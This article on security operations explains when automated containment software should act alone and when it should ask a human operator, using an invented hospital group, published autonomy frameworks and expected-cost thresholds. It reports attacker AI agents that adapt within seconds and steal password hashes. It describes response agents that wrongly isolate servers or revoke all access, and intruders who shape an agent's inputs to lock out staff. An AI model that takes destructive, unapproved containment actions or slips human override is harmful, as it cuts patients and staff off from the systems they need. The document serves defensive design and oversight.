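# When automated cyber containment should stop and ask a human operator

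## What automated containment does, and why some decisions go to people

Automated containment uses software to limit a cyberattack in progress without waiting for a person to carry out each step. The software might lock a user account, isolate a computer from the network or block traffic from an internet address. Antivirus programs have done a modest version of this for decades by quarantining infected files. Current products can go as far as disconnecting a server that a whole organisation depends on, which interrupts everyone's work as well as the attack. Organisations therefore let software take some of these actions alone and reserve others for a person.

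The operator is the person on duty who can approve, refuse, stop or reverse a response. Operators usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the in-house or hired team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. A response agent is software that chooses or carries out responses.

An invented hospital group shows how these parts work together. Of its 5,500 staff accounts, 5,000 belong to people who work on site by day and 500 to people who log in at night or from abroad. Every ward depends on a single patient-record server. One operator is on duty per shift.

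### One incident, from log entry to recovery

Computers log most of what happens on them. The current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), calls any such observable occurrence an event, whether it is a login attempt or a software update. At 02:10 one night in the invented hospital group, a pharmacist's account logs in from a country where nobody has used it before. This event is unremarkable so far, because 500 staff routinely log in at night or from abroad. Four minutes later the account starts contacting dozens of other computers. Detection software links the login to this activity and raises an alert, a message to the SOC that something may be wrong, usually with a score attached.

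The next step is to decide whether the alert reflects a real attack. The pharmacist may be catching up on work from a holiday flat, and the traffic may come from a stock-control program she left running. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to compare the activity with written criteria and known false alarms before they declare an incident, and then to estimate how severe and urgent it is.

If the verdict is "attack", a person or an automated system contains it by locking the account and isolating the laptop, so that the intruder gets no further. The intruder's tools stay in place until staff remove them. Then, in recovery, staff restore systems from clean backups, change passwords, check that the restored machines work and give the pharmacist her account back. Containment may take seconds, but Nelson and colleagues observe that recovery now often takes weeks or months.

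Many SOCs prepare these steps in a playbook, a written or coded sequence for one kind of incident. The invented hospital's playbook for a stolen account might be to lock the account, end its open sessions, isolate the computer, and telephone the owner. Software can run a coded playbook from start to finish, or it can escalate, which means stopping before any step and passing the decision to the operator.

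Common containment actions are similar across products. Microsoft describes several in its documentation for Defender XDR, a commercial security suite. "Device contain" blocks traffic to and from a suspicious computer. "Disable user" suspends an account, which keeps the intruder out of its mailbox and away from other machines. "Contain user" is a temporary measure against a suspicious identity that tries to reach other protected computers. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, staff manually release a contained account or device by selecting it on the incident screen.

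Nelson and colleagues list automatic containment among the things an organisation should consider. They recommend more firmly that staff be able to choose and perform containment themselves, instead of the automated measures or in addition to them. They also describe teams that delay containment to gather evidence, diverting an intruder into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and watching for a while. A detection score cannot determine whether to do this. The delay can let the intruder reach other systems, so the guide tells teams to consult the legal department first.

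### What the agent decides for itself

A fixed-rule agent applies decisions its author made in advance. During an incident, it only checks whether the conditions for each action hold. A rule in the invented hospital might lock any account that logs in from a new country and contacts more than twenty computers within five minutes. If the pharmacist's account met those conditions, the rule would lock it whether or not she was on holiday. It would also miss an intruder who contacted only nineteen computers in that time.

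An agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses from a fixed list of actions using a policy, which is a learned mapping from the state of the network to a response. Developers produce the policy by letting the agent try actions in simulated networks and rewarding good outcomes, rather than by writing individual rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed this work in 2023 with the Alan Turing Institute in London and judged the agents' abilities "rudimentary and incomplete" compared with the complexity of real networks. That judgement is now three years old, but developers still face the underlying difficulty that a real network never quite matches the simulated one.

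Language-model agents have the most freedom. They choose which evidence to fetch, interpret it, pick a tool to call, and repeat the cycle with the result. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) contrast older monitoring, which compares alerts with fixed thresholds, with agents that can widen a search from one account to related users and machines. In the invented hospital, an agent might check the staff rota, find that the pharmacist has booked leave abroad, and judge an attack less likely. It might also misread the rota. Lazer and colleagues warn that agents become harder to predict and audit as they gain autonomy.

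Products mix these designs. *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, an announcement from the security vendor carried by Help Net Security, describes a language model that reasons over an investigation and then calls "response snippets", blocks of action that the customer's staff built and checked beforehand. The model can choose which block to use but has much less control over what the block does.

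Marketing blurs the differences. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, separates automation, which carries out predefined tasks, from autonomy, which adapts to situations the designers never programmed. His example is XBOW, a system for finding security holes that its makers advertised as needing no human input, although their own security team reviewed its reports before submitting them. His firm builds a rival tool, so he has an interest in the comparison. Even so, a buyer who takes "autonomous" at face value may stop supervising software that still needs supervision. Researchers have proposed graded scales of autonomy, but for a SOC the operator's role when a particular action runs matters more.

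### In, on and out of the loop

With a person in the loop, each action waits for approval. The invented hospital's agent would prepare the command to isolate the patient-record server but run it only after the operator agreed. With a person on the loop, the action runs at once while someone watches and can stop or reverse it. The agent would lock the pharmacist's account, and the operator would see this on a screen and unlock it if the pharmacist telephoned. With people out of the loop, the action runs with nobody in a position to intervene, and people learn of it only if they check the logs.

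These arrangements apply to actions rather than products, so one agent can work under all of them in one night. Writers also define the terms differently. Mayoral-Vilches counts any point at which a person holds a veto as "in the loop", even if the review comes later, which would include much of what others call "on the loop".

Being on the loop is also the easiest arrangement to claim without having it. It requires an operator who notices the action and can undo it before it does serious harm. If the invented hospital's only operator spends half an hour on the phone about something else, every action taken in that time is in effect out of the loop, even if the hospital's policy describes it as on the loop.

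### How fast intruders spread

The case for letting software act alone is mostly about time. Asking an operator for approval helps only if detection, verdict, approval and action are all finished before the intruder reaches the next system. The usual measure of the intruder's speed is breakout time, which CrowdStrike (2026), a seller of security software, defines as the time from first access to movement onto another system. CrowdStrike put the 2025 average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest, which sells automated response, found a similar average of 34 minutes in its own customers' incidents that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*.

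Newer figures suggest that breakout time is becoming a less useful measure. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, reported in November that CrowdStrike is moving away from the measure, which was almost two hours in the company's 2018 report. A CrowdStrike executive told him that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. In one campaign, which hit at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations, CrowdStrike saw an agent change tactics 29 seconds after network defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords) from a domain controller, the server that checks logins for the whole network. Unit 42, the research arm of the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, instead measures the time from first access to data theft, which was 72 minutes in its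 fastest cases.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the median time between a break-in and the hand-off of access to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The hand-off is now nearly part of the break-in, because the first group often installs the second group's malware directly. The figure does not measure how fast intruders cross a network. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) adds that only 9% of investigations involved such a division of labour. In one of them, roughly 70 minutes passed before the second group began working by hand. Over the same year, the median time that intruders stayed undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of espionage and North Korean IT workers who had got themselves hired. A ten-minute wait for approval makes almost no difference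 against an intruder who stays for months.

Nearly all these measurements come from companies that sell the remedy, though the companies do not all draw the same lesson from them. *Nowhere, man*, a yearly report from another vendor, Sophos, carries the tagline that AI hype "didn’t deliver a sea change for practical defense". The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers, provides a rare set of times from a victim with nothing to sell. Columbus reports that AI agents carried out most of an attack on it in September 2026. Its mean time to detect was 19 minutes, but its first response took 19 hours and containment another nine. A staffed SOC should do much better, since the volunteers had to assemble in person. Still, detection accounted for very little of the delay, and an approval button would not have helped because nobody was there to use it.

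ReliaQuest claims that containment takes an average of four minutes with its automation and 16 hours by hand. The Dutch case makes the 16-hour figure plausible. But containment times don't measure how often the software contained the wrong thing.

In the hypothetical hospital, the pharmacist's account logged in at 02:10 and the alert came at 02:14. If the operator approves containment at 02:24, she acts 15 minutes before an intruder moving at the average pace CrowdStrike reports would reach another system. An intruder as fast as the record case would have reached another system before the alert came, so even an agent acting alone could only have limited further spread. The case for automatic action is strongest between those extremes, when the alert comes before the intruder spreads but the operator's answer would come too late.

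### What a wrongful containment can stop

Wrongful containment is containment of a legitimate user, system or activity. If the invented hospital's agent locks the pharmacist out by mistake, one person loses access for part of a night, but if it wrongly isolates the patient-record server, every ward loses its records at once, which is roughly the disruption a ransomware gang would aim for. Isolating the server can be the wrong choice even when the intruder is real, because the intruder may do less harm in the next ten minutes than the shutdown would.

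Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, describes a military-style agent, developed in a NATO research project, that runs on a computer and fights malware there. He concedes that the agent may "break" the computer it defends or delete important data, and that no design can rule this out. He argues that this risk has to be weighed against the losses that follow if the agent does nothing.

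He then rejects real-time human intervention as a safeguard because he thinks it is likely to make matters worse. He compares it to a passenger who is out of practice at driving grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car. Cyber events are too brief and too numerous for human attention. He thinks people should instead shape the agent beforehand, through its goals, rules and training examples, and adjust it afterwards.

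It is doubtful how far this applies to a hospital. Kott assumes a vehicle or robot that has no expert on board, and malware that has cut or faked its link to any control centre. A SOC with an operator on duty is seldom in that position, and the decision to isolate a server can often wait two minutes. Kott also accepts that safety may, in exceptional cases, require the agent to contact a human controller. CSET, drawing on interviews with government and other experts, took the opposite view on control and listed the operator's ability to redirect or terminate the system among the requirements for fielding one. Part of the disagreement depends on how often operators judge correctly under pressure, which needs to be measured.

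### Deployment in 2026

Commercial products already contain attacks without asking an operator first. Microsoft's suite does so after combining signals from several sources into what the company considers a high-confidence incident. Microsoft acknowledges that security teams sometimes hesitate over automatic action because of its possible effects on an organisation. According to its configuration guide, customers can exclude chosen user accounts from such action. In July 2026, SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) announced the general release of an agent that contains high-confidence threats to accounts on its own.

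SentinelOne promotes customers' control over its AI as a selling point. In the release it announced in August, customers set where the AI acts alone and where it stops for human sign-off, and they can trace and override each action. The company reports more than 8,500 critical autonomous investigations a day, with over a third of eligible customers using the feature. The figures do not include how many of those investigations ended in a containment that no person had approved. At the time of the announcement, SentinelOne expected the new workflow functions to reach general release later in the quarter.

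Governments appear more cautious, at least in what they disclose. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) looked for a government defensive system that acted autonomously to use as a test case for their framework, found none, and made up a hypothetical one. In every publicly disclosed system they located, the software detected threats and alerted an analyst, who kept authority over each action. They mention this only in passing and give three examples (threat-hunting tools at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency's Turbine family and pilots at the Department of Homeland Security), so it is weak evidence about governments in general and no evidence about classified systems. Nayak and colleagues also observe that autonomous defences often lack a real-time override by design, because their makers sell them on machine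 speed.

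## Sorting response actions by the harm they can do

Before an organisation lets software contain threats on its own, its staff need a list of every action the response agent can take. The permissions on the agent's login are a better source for this list than playbooks, which include only the actions somebody planned. If the login can delete mailboxes, the list should include that action even if no playbook mentions it. This matters most for language-model agents, which choose their own tools.

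An agent still needs permission to take an action on the list. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil, in *Separating Capability from Permission*, rate what an agent can do and what it may do on separate five-step scales. They write about business agents in general, and compare them to an employee who could do a task unaided but still needs a signature for it. A more capable model raises the most an organisation might allow, but the organisation sets the actual level of permission according to the risk and whether it can undo the action.

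### One command, two targets

In the invented hospital, the commands to isolate an unused laptop and the patient-record server differ only in the machine name. Isolating the laptop disrupts nobody, but isolating the server stops work on every ward. Staff therefore use six criteria to grade each action together with its target.

Reversibility is whether a rehearsed procedure can undo the action within a stated time. Time to restore is how long people wait until they can work again, which may be much longer than the undo command takes to run. Blast radius is everything the action affects, directly or through dependencies. Staff also grade the importance of the asset and the number of people affected, including patients who don't use the systems themselves. Data exposed is any data that the response itself reveals, copies or puts at risk of loss, as when an agent copies a whole mailbox for inspection.

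Whether an action can be reversed depends heavily on the setting. Zheng and colleagues count a change to stored source code as reversible, since a programmer can restore the earlier version, but they don't count a command to an industrial chemical process as reversible.

Some actions are harder to undo than they look. On 6 February 2025, an employee at Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, was handling a complaint about a phishing site stored on R2, the company's file-storage service. Instead of disabling that one site, the employee disabled the gateway to all of R2, and every request to the service failed for 59 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Staff took about half an hour to find the cause. They could not reverse the action directly, and the internal tool they tried next was down because it relied on R2. Another team with deeper access had to restore the gateway.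 Customers lost no stored files, but some log-delivery jobs lost up to 13.6% of their data, which restoring the gateway did not recover.

A person made this mistake, so it isn't evidence of how often software errs. But Cloudflare had not configured its abuse system to recognise the company's own production accounts and refuse to disable them, so the system would not have stopped software from making the same mistake. Cloudflare has since added that safeguard and begun work on requiring a second person's approval for such actions.

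Many SOCs guard against this with a list of exempt machines. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a practitioner's guide, has the agent check a "do not isolate" list of essential servers, then seek human approval if the machine is tagged "production" or "high value". It also requires approval before the agent disables an administrator's account, and it gives a rollback step for every action. These rules are sensible, although the guide reports no trial of them. But an exemption list protects only the servers somebody remembered to add. The agent at the invented hospital instead may isolate only machines in named classes and has to ask about everything else, including a server installed yesterday.

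### Turning six grades into one decision

Averaging the grades is a bad way to combine them because low scores can hide severe ones. Suppose the hospital scores each item from 1 (harmless) to 4 (severe), and isolating the patient-record server gets 1 for reversibility, 2 for time to restore, 4 each for blast radius, importance and people affected, and 1 for data exposed. The average is 16 ÷ 6, or about 2.7, which looks moderate even though wards have no access to their records while the server is isolated. A simple undo command doesn't reduce that harm. The hospital therefore starts with the worst score and lowers it only for a stated reason. A playbook with several steps gets the grade of its worst step.

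The table gives the results for eight actions. All the times and decisions in it are invented.

| Action and target | Undo and time to restore | Blast radius and people affected | Importance of asset | Data exposed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an account's owner on the staff rota | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Low | One person's shifts and leave | Runs alone |
| Block one outside internet address | Block expires after an hour | Anyone using that address | Low | None | Runs alone, within a cap |
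| Lock one ordinary staff account | Operator unlocks it in 5 minutes, after a phone call | The owner and anyone waiting for the owner's work | Medium | None | Runs alone, within a cap, unless the owner is on call |
| Isolate a spare laptop | 5 minutes | Nobody | Low | None | Runs alone, within a cap |
| Isolate a staff laptop in use | 5 minutes | One person | Medium | Unsaved work | Runs alone, within a cap |
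| Isolate the computer that controls a ward's drug cabinet | 20 minutes | One ward and its patients | High | Recent entries in the drug log | Operator approves |
| Isolate the patient-record server | 90 minutes, including reconnection | Every ward | Highest | Entries in progress | Never runs alone |
| Reset all 5,500 staff passwords at once | Several days | All staff | Highest | Temporary passwords in transit | Never runs alone |

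The agent needs an operator's approval to isolate either the drug cabinet's computer or the patient-record server. The hospital might one day let it isolate the cabinet's computer without approval, once the ward has a second computer and staff have rehearsed the switch. The hospital has ruled this out for the server and the mass password reset, however high the agent's confidence score. Its systems accept those two commands only with the operator's own login, so the agent cannot run them by itself even if it concludes they are justified.

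The on-call exception exists because counting the people whose accounts are locked can understate the harm. Locking the pharmacist's account affects only her if she is on holiday, but if she is the only pharmacist on call that night, wards may wait for drugs that nobody else can release.

### How published schemes set the level

Published schemes agree that autonomy should come in steps, but they differ over what moves an action from one step to the next.

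Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, describe five levels. At level 0 analysts do everything by hand, and at level 1 software scores alerts and recommends steps. At level 2 it prepares a response and waits for approval before isolating critical servers or privileged accounts. Level 3 software isolates compromised computers by itself and turns to analysts when it is uncertain or meets a new pattern of attack. At level 4 it handles the whole response, and people audit it periodically. Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for the amount of autonomy, A:

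A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the software, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The two λs are weights. Trust depends on the software's explainability, past performance and uncertainty. A score of about 0.7 to 0.8 corresponds to level 3, and 0.9 or more to level 4.

The formula has no term for reversibility, and it lets high trust cancel out risk. Take the isolation of the patient-record server, which is a simple command (C = 0.2) with the highest possible risk (R = 1), and set both weights at 0.5. With trust at 0.5, A is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.70, which is level 3. With trust at 0.9, A rises to 0.94 and the software isolates the server without approval. When the weights add up to one, every action scores at least 0.9 once trust reaches 0.9. But software can earn trust on thousands of laptops without becoming any safer to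 use on the server. The paper's written examples are more cautious, since they place critical servers at level 2, where actions need approval. An organisation that borrows from the paper would do better to follow the examples.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, also uses five levels, from manual work to full autonomy, but he assigns them by conditions instead of a sum. The conditions are how severe a mistake would be, whether it can be reversed, how urgent the decision is, whether something independent of the agent can check its judgement, and how far an attacker can shape what the agent sees. Reversibility matters most to him because it "converts an error into a cost". To qualify for full autonomy, an action must combine a fast automatic undo, low consequences, a strong independent check and little exposure to attackers, as sorting and enriching alerts does.

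At Ghanem's level 3, an accountable person authorises an "envelope" of actions and limits in advance, and the agent acts within it while someone can veto or halt it. Blocking addresses belongs at this level if the blocks expire automatically and are rate-limited. Isolating a production computer belongs here only if staff have tested a way to restore it automatically. Otherwise it drops to level 2, where an operator approves each isolation. People keep some decisions at every level, including whether to change the envelope, retrain a detection model or switch off a security control.

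Taken alone, his assignment rule can place an action at level 3 when a strong independent check exists and there is no time for human review, even if the action is harmful and hard to undo. His definition of level 3 excludes such actions because it covers only reversible actions with bounded consequences. If an action falls outside those limits and cannot wait, the machine may not take it. As a result, an intruder will sometimes damage the invented hospital's server before the operator answers, and the hospital should accept this drawback knowingly.

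Ghanem's point about attackers is a useful addition to the hospital's six. If an agent locks accounts after repeated failed logins, an intruder can lock out a doctor by typing wrong passwords. The lock still scores well on the table because it is reversible and affects one person.

Of these two schemes, only the one from Mohsin and colleagues has been tested. They put an assistant built on a language model in a simulated SOC for a port, with 55 virtual machines, while one team attacked and another defended. The assistant worked mostly at level 2, with a limited move to level 3 for low-risk tasks. Mean time to respond fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and false positives fell from 70% to 35%. These figures are encouraging for the assistant, but the exercise did not compare this way of assigning levels with any other. Analysts also had to reverse some unintended blocks, and the results do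 not include the number. Ghanem presents the central claims of his scheme as hypotheses for others to test.

### SecODD's authorised domain

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, start from self-driving cars. A manufacturer may declare that a car drives itself only on certain roads and in certain weather, and engineers call those conditions its operational design domain. Kang and colleagues define a similar domain for a response agent:

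ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

A is the set of asset classes, T the time windows, D the levels of data sensitivity and P the possible responses. The multiplication signs stand for every combination of one item from each set, and ⊆ means that the organisation authorises only some of those combinations. If the invented hospital has four asset classes, three time windows, three sensitivity levels and five responses, there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 180 combinations. One permitted combination might be "staff laptop, normal hours, internal data, isolate".

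Authorising combinations is stricter than keeping four separate lists. Suppose the hospital lets the agent isolate laptops and slow down traffic to the patient-record server. Separate lists would include both assets and both responses, so an agent that checked the lists one by one would conclude that it may isolate the server.

In the worked example, an ordinary company lets its agent isolate or revoke access on non-production computers and test identities, but requires two approvals for the same actions on production logins and customer-facing services. The agent's domain excludes maintenance, migration and deployment periods. It also excludes sensitive personal data, unless the company has explicitly authorised the action beforehand. A hospital would have trouble applying the rule on personal data because almost all its systems hold such data. It would need finer distinctions, perhaps between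 a laptop that displays records and the server that stores them.

Kang and colleagues then describe four control states for the agent.

- Advisory: the agent proposes an action and a person approves it.
- Reversible automated: the agent acts alone, provided that staff can undo the action within a fixed time budget.
- High-impact automated: the agent takes a serious action that the organisation authorised in advance, and people must review it afterwards.
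- Halt: the organisation suspends the agent and cuts its authority to a minimum.

With a budget of ten minutes, isolating the hospital's laptops would fit the reversible state, but isolating the drug-cabinet computer, at 20 minutes, would not. The agent moves between states in response to events such as an alarm, an operator's override or a failed check on a software update.

SecODD differs most from Ghanem in its high-impact state, which allows grave actions to run automatically. The difference is smaller in practice because Kang and colleagues require two people to approve high-impact actions that affect logins, customer-facing systems or policies shared between organisations, which are most of the actions anyone would worry about. The paper also sets duties and evidence requirements for each degree of autonomy.

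SecODD, like Ghanem's scheme, is untested. Kang and colleagues apply it to two invented incidents and mark which controls would have passed or failed, but they say these marks are illustrations rather than measurements.

### An approved migration that looks like ransomware

In one of the two incidents, an agent detects many files being renamed on a critical application server. Ransomware often renames files as it encrypts them, so the agent isolates the server, ends the open sessions and freezes the account the application runs under. But the activity is an approved bulk migration, and the agent has cut off a service that customers use.

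The organisation's controls mostly work. The logs are complete, a qualified person could have intervened in time, and the rollback succeeds. The failure is that the agent had no information about the migration, because nobody had added it to the declared domain. Kang and colleagues would switch the agent to the advisory state whenever information about planned changes is missing or out of date. They would also require two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and suspend the agent's authority if it keeps making the same mistake on the same class of critical system.

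The paper classes this agent as "reversible automated", which is too lenient because the agent's playbook includes freezing the account behind a critical application, the paper's own example of a high-impact action. The mistake is easy to make because the playbook starts with a network isolation that staff can reverse in minutes, and the freeze comes later.

The paper does not discuss the risk that an intruder could learn the migration schedule and attack while the agent can only advise. A hospital that adopts the rule should have an operator watching during every planned change and should keep the advisory-only periods short. SecODD also has an exception that may temporarily permit the isolation of a production server when there is a severe ransomware warning and fresh proof that the systems involved are in a trustworthy state. A migration can produce such a warning, so the exception also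 needs to require a check of the change calendar.

### Four hundred small isolations

Grading actions one at a time misses harm that builds up across them. Suppose a faulty detection update makes the invented hospital's agent mistake a routine program on 400 staff laptops for malware. Isolating a laptop affects one person and takes five minutes to undo, so each isolation meets the table's criteria for acting without approval. Together, the isolations keep 400 people from working, and one operator would need more than 33 hours to release the laptops individually. Mistaken isolations tend to happen many at a time, because one wrong rule or bad signal reaches every machine at once.

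A similar incident affected users of Microsoft Entra ID, the service that checks logins for Microsoft's business customers, in April 2025. Microsoft found that it had been recording certain login tokens in full when it should have kept only data about them. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which would normally require users, at most, to log in again. But the procedure also generated false alerts that the users' passwords might have leaked, and accounts at many organisations were locked.

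Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) is an administrator's first-hand account of being locked out of their own account on a Saturday morning. The log showed that a Microsoft process the administrator did not recognise had revoked the account's tokens at 05:01 UTC. A password reset restored access. No other account in that organisation was affected. Elsewhere, one service provider found about a third of its accounts locked and a security firm received more than 20,000 notifications overnight, according to a BleepingComputer report copied on the website Wancore. Both figures come from Reddit posts and have not been independently confirmed.

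The cause is better established than the scale. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) quotes an email in which a Microsoft spokesperson admitted that the company had "inadvertently generated security alerts". However, Microsoft's statement dates the alerts to 20 April, while the administrator's log has 19 April, and a support engineer reportedly blamed the rollout of a new feature for detecting leaked passwords.

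One customer's error code points to a conditional access policy, a rule that blocks logins under set conditions, such as a high risk rating. If most of the lockouts happened this way, Microsoft's software issued a false warning and the customers' software acted on it without human approval. Blast radius therefore has to include other automated systems that react to the agent's actions. Even a seemingly harmless action, such as cancelling a token, can cause harm if another system treats it as proof of a break-in.

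The second invented incident in SecODD is more extreme. After maintenance, a server's clock drifts, so staff's one-time login codes stop matching. The agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and revokes everyone's access at once. Kang and colleagues list the lack of a "blast-radius cap" among the causes. They would remove organisation-wide revocation from the agent's default powers and leave it narrower responses, such as slowing down login attempts, asking for extra proof of identity or blocking only the sources of the failures.

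A cap limits how many actions the agent may take before it has to ask. The invented hospital allows ten laptop isolations in any 60 minutes. When the faulty update arrives, the agent isolates ten laptops, stops, and sends the operator one request about the other 390. Releasing the ten takes 50 minutes at most. The operator is also much more likely to spot the error from ten identical alerts about the same program than from any one of them.

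The number should depend on how fast staff can repair mistakes. If releasing a laptop takes five minutes, one operator doing nothing else can release twelve in an hour, so ten is already near the limit. Ghanem leaves such thresholds to the person responsible for the system.

The hospital counts isolations over the previous 60 minutes, because a count that restarts on the hour would let the agent isolate ten laptops at 01:59 and ten more at 02:00. Ten an hour still adds up to 240 in a day, so a second limit caps how many laptops may be isolated at the same time. The hospital also sets a limit for each ward, since ten isolations on one ward could stop its work, while ten spread over the whole group are a nuisance. If the hospital runs several security products, they need to share one count, or each will use up a full allowance.

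Caps do the most harm when the attack is real. If ransomware spreads to 400 laptops in a few minutes, the agent will reach its limit of ten and stop just when speed matters most. An intruder might also set off ten false alarms on purpose to use up the limit. The hospital therefore lets the operator raise the cap for one incident with a single approval. In the meantime, the agent can still take milder steps, such as blocking the address that the malware contacts. Some laptops will still be lost while she decides. A higher cap would save more of them in a real attack but cut off more staff in a false alarm, and the hospital cannot choose the cap well without knowing how often its agent is wrong.

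## Setting the threshold for acting without approval

Grading determines which actions the invented hospital's agent may take alone, but a permitted action can still be a mistake. Isolating a staff laptop helps if an intruder is using it, and otherwise just stops somebody working. The agent therefore needs a threshold, the value of an estimate above which it acts and below which it asks or waits. Calculating the threshold from expected harm is better than picking a round number such as 0.9, because the right value depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

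### Comparing the cost of acting, asking and watching

The calculation uses five quantities.

- p is the probability that the alert is a real attack.
- F is the harm of a wrongful containment.
- D is the extra damage an intruder does while the agent waits for an operator.
- M is the damage if nobody does anything.
- h is the cost of one review, mostly the operator's time.

We assume for now that the operator never makes a mistake. If the agent acts at once, it does harm only when the alert is false, so the average loss is (1 − p)F. If it asks, the review always takes h from the hospital, and the delay adds D when the attack is real, so the average loss is pD + h. If it only watches, the hospital loses M when the attack is real, so the average loss is pM.

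Acting is cheaper than asking when

(1 − p)F < pD + h

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives F − h < p(F + D), and therefore

p > (F − h) / (F + D)

For a staff laptop, suppose a wrongful isolation costs $200, the delay costs $5,000 and a review costs $30. The threshold is 170 ÷ 5,200, or about 0.03. The agent should isolate the laptop even if 19 out of 20 such alerts are false, because a wrongful isolation costs far less than giving a real intruder ten more minutes. For the patient-record server, where a wrongful isolation costs $100,000, the delay costs $50,000 and a review still costs $30, the threshold is 99,970 ÷ 150,000, or about 0.67.

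There is also a lower threshold, for asking the operator. Asking has a lower expected loss than watching when p > h / (M − D), so when p is below that value, an alert isn't worth the operator's time. The table gives both thresholds for four cases, using invented figures.

| Action | F | D | M | Watch below | Act above, on cost alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a staff laptop | $200 | $5,000 | $20,000 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
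| Lock the pharmacist's account while she is on holiday | $100 | $5,000 | $20,000 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Lock the same account while she is the only pharmacist on call | $20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | 0.002 | 0.80 |
| Isolate the patient-record server | $100,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 | 0.0001 | 0.67 |

The pharmacist's two rows have the same command and account and differ only in the staff rota, which changes the threshold from 0.01 to 0.80. A single cut-off for "lock account" would therefore be badly wrong in one of the two cases.

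D depends on how long the operator takes to answer, including time spent on earlier requests. If D doubled for the server on a busy night, the threshold would fall to 0.50.

Isolating the server stops work on every ward whether or not there is an intruder, but the formula counts that harm only when there is no intruder. This doesn't affect the choice between acting and asking, because an operator who approves the isolation causes the same interruption. When the choice is between acting and watching, however, acting is certain to cause harm F, so it is better only when p exceeds F ÷ M, which is 0.2 for the server. The formula also somewhat undervalues asking, because it leaves out the possibility that an operator may think of a gentler step than the one the agent proposed.

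### Chow's rule

Statisticians studied the choice between acting and asking long before anyone applied it to cyberattacks. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, can do better by declining to answer when it is unsure. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) gives the example of a program that diagnoses an illness only when it is 80% confident and otherwise recommends more tests. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) surveys the large literature on this idea.

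Much of the work on setting this threshold goes back to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for either kind of mistake and c for declining to answer, and let p be the estimated probability that the correct answer is "yes". *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two categories: answer "yes" when p is above 1 − c, "no" when p is below c, and decline in between. If c is 0.2, the program answers "yes" when p is above 0.8 and "no" when p is below 0.2.

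The hospital's rule becomes Chow's when F = M = 1, D = 0 and h = c. The important difference is D, because Chow's rule assigns the same loss to declining whatever the truth is, while a SOC that stops to ask loses more when the attack is real. This lowers the upper threshold, which is why the laptop's threshold is so far below any probability that would look like confidence.

Under Chow's rule, if the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. The hospital can therefore tolerate poor estimates of p over most of the range, as long as it can tell whether an alert falls above or below 0.03 or 0.67.

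*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which never happens in practice. One alternative it describes is to minimise cost while keeping the share of declined cases below a fixed limit. This might suit a SOC with one operator, because counting the requests she handles in a shift is easier than estimating the cost of an outage.

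### When the operator makes mistakes

Real operators approve some false alarms and refuse some real attacks. Call these shares a and b. Asking now has three sources of harm besides the review. Real attacks that the operator approves for containment still cost D, those she refuses cost M, and false alarms she approves cost F. The average cost of asking is

p[(1 − b)D + bM] + (1 − p)aF + h

and acting is cheaper when

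p > ((1 − a)F − h) / ((1 − a)F + (1 − b)D + bM)

Suppose the hospital's operator approves half of all false alarms about the server and refuses one real attack in ten. The top of the fraction is 49,970 and the bottom is 50,000 + 45,000 + 50,000, so the threshold drops from 0.67 to about 0.34. If the operator approved everything, the threshold would fall below zero. Under the formula, the agent would then never ask her, because asking would add delay and expense without preventing any wrongful containment.

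The lower threshold doesn't by itself justify more automation, because the agent hasn't improved. For an alert with an even chance of being real, the average cost is $50,000 if the agent acts at once, $25,030 if it asks a perfect operator, and $72,530 if it asks the error-prone one. Letting the agent act alone would therefore save about $22,500 per alert compared with poor review, but bringing review close to perfect would save more than twice as much. The hospital should first find out why its operator approves so many false alarms, and automate more only if better information, training or staffing doesn't help.

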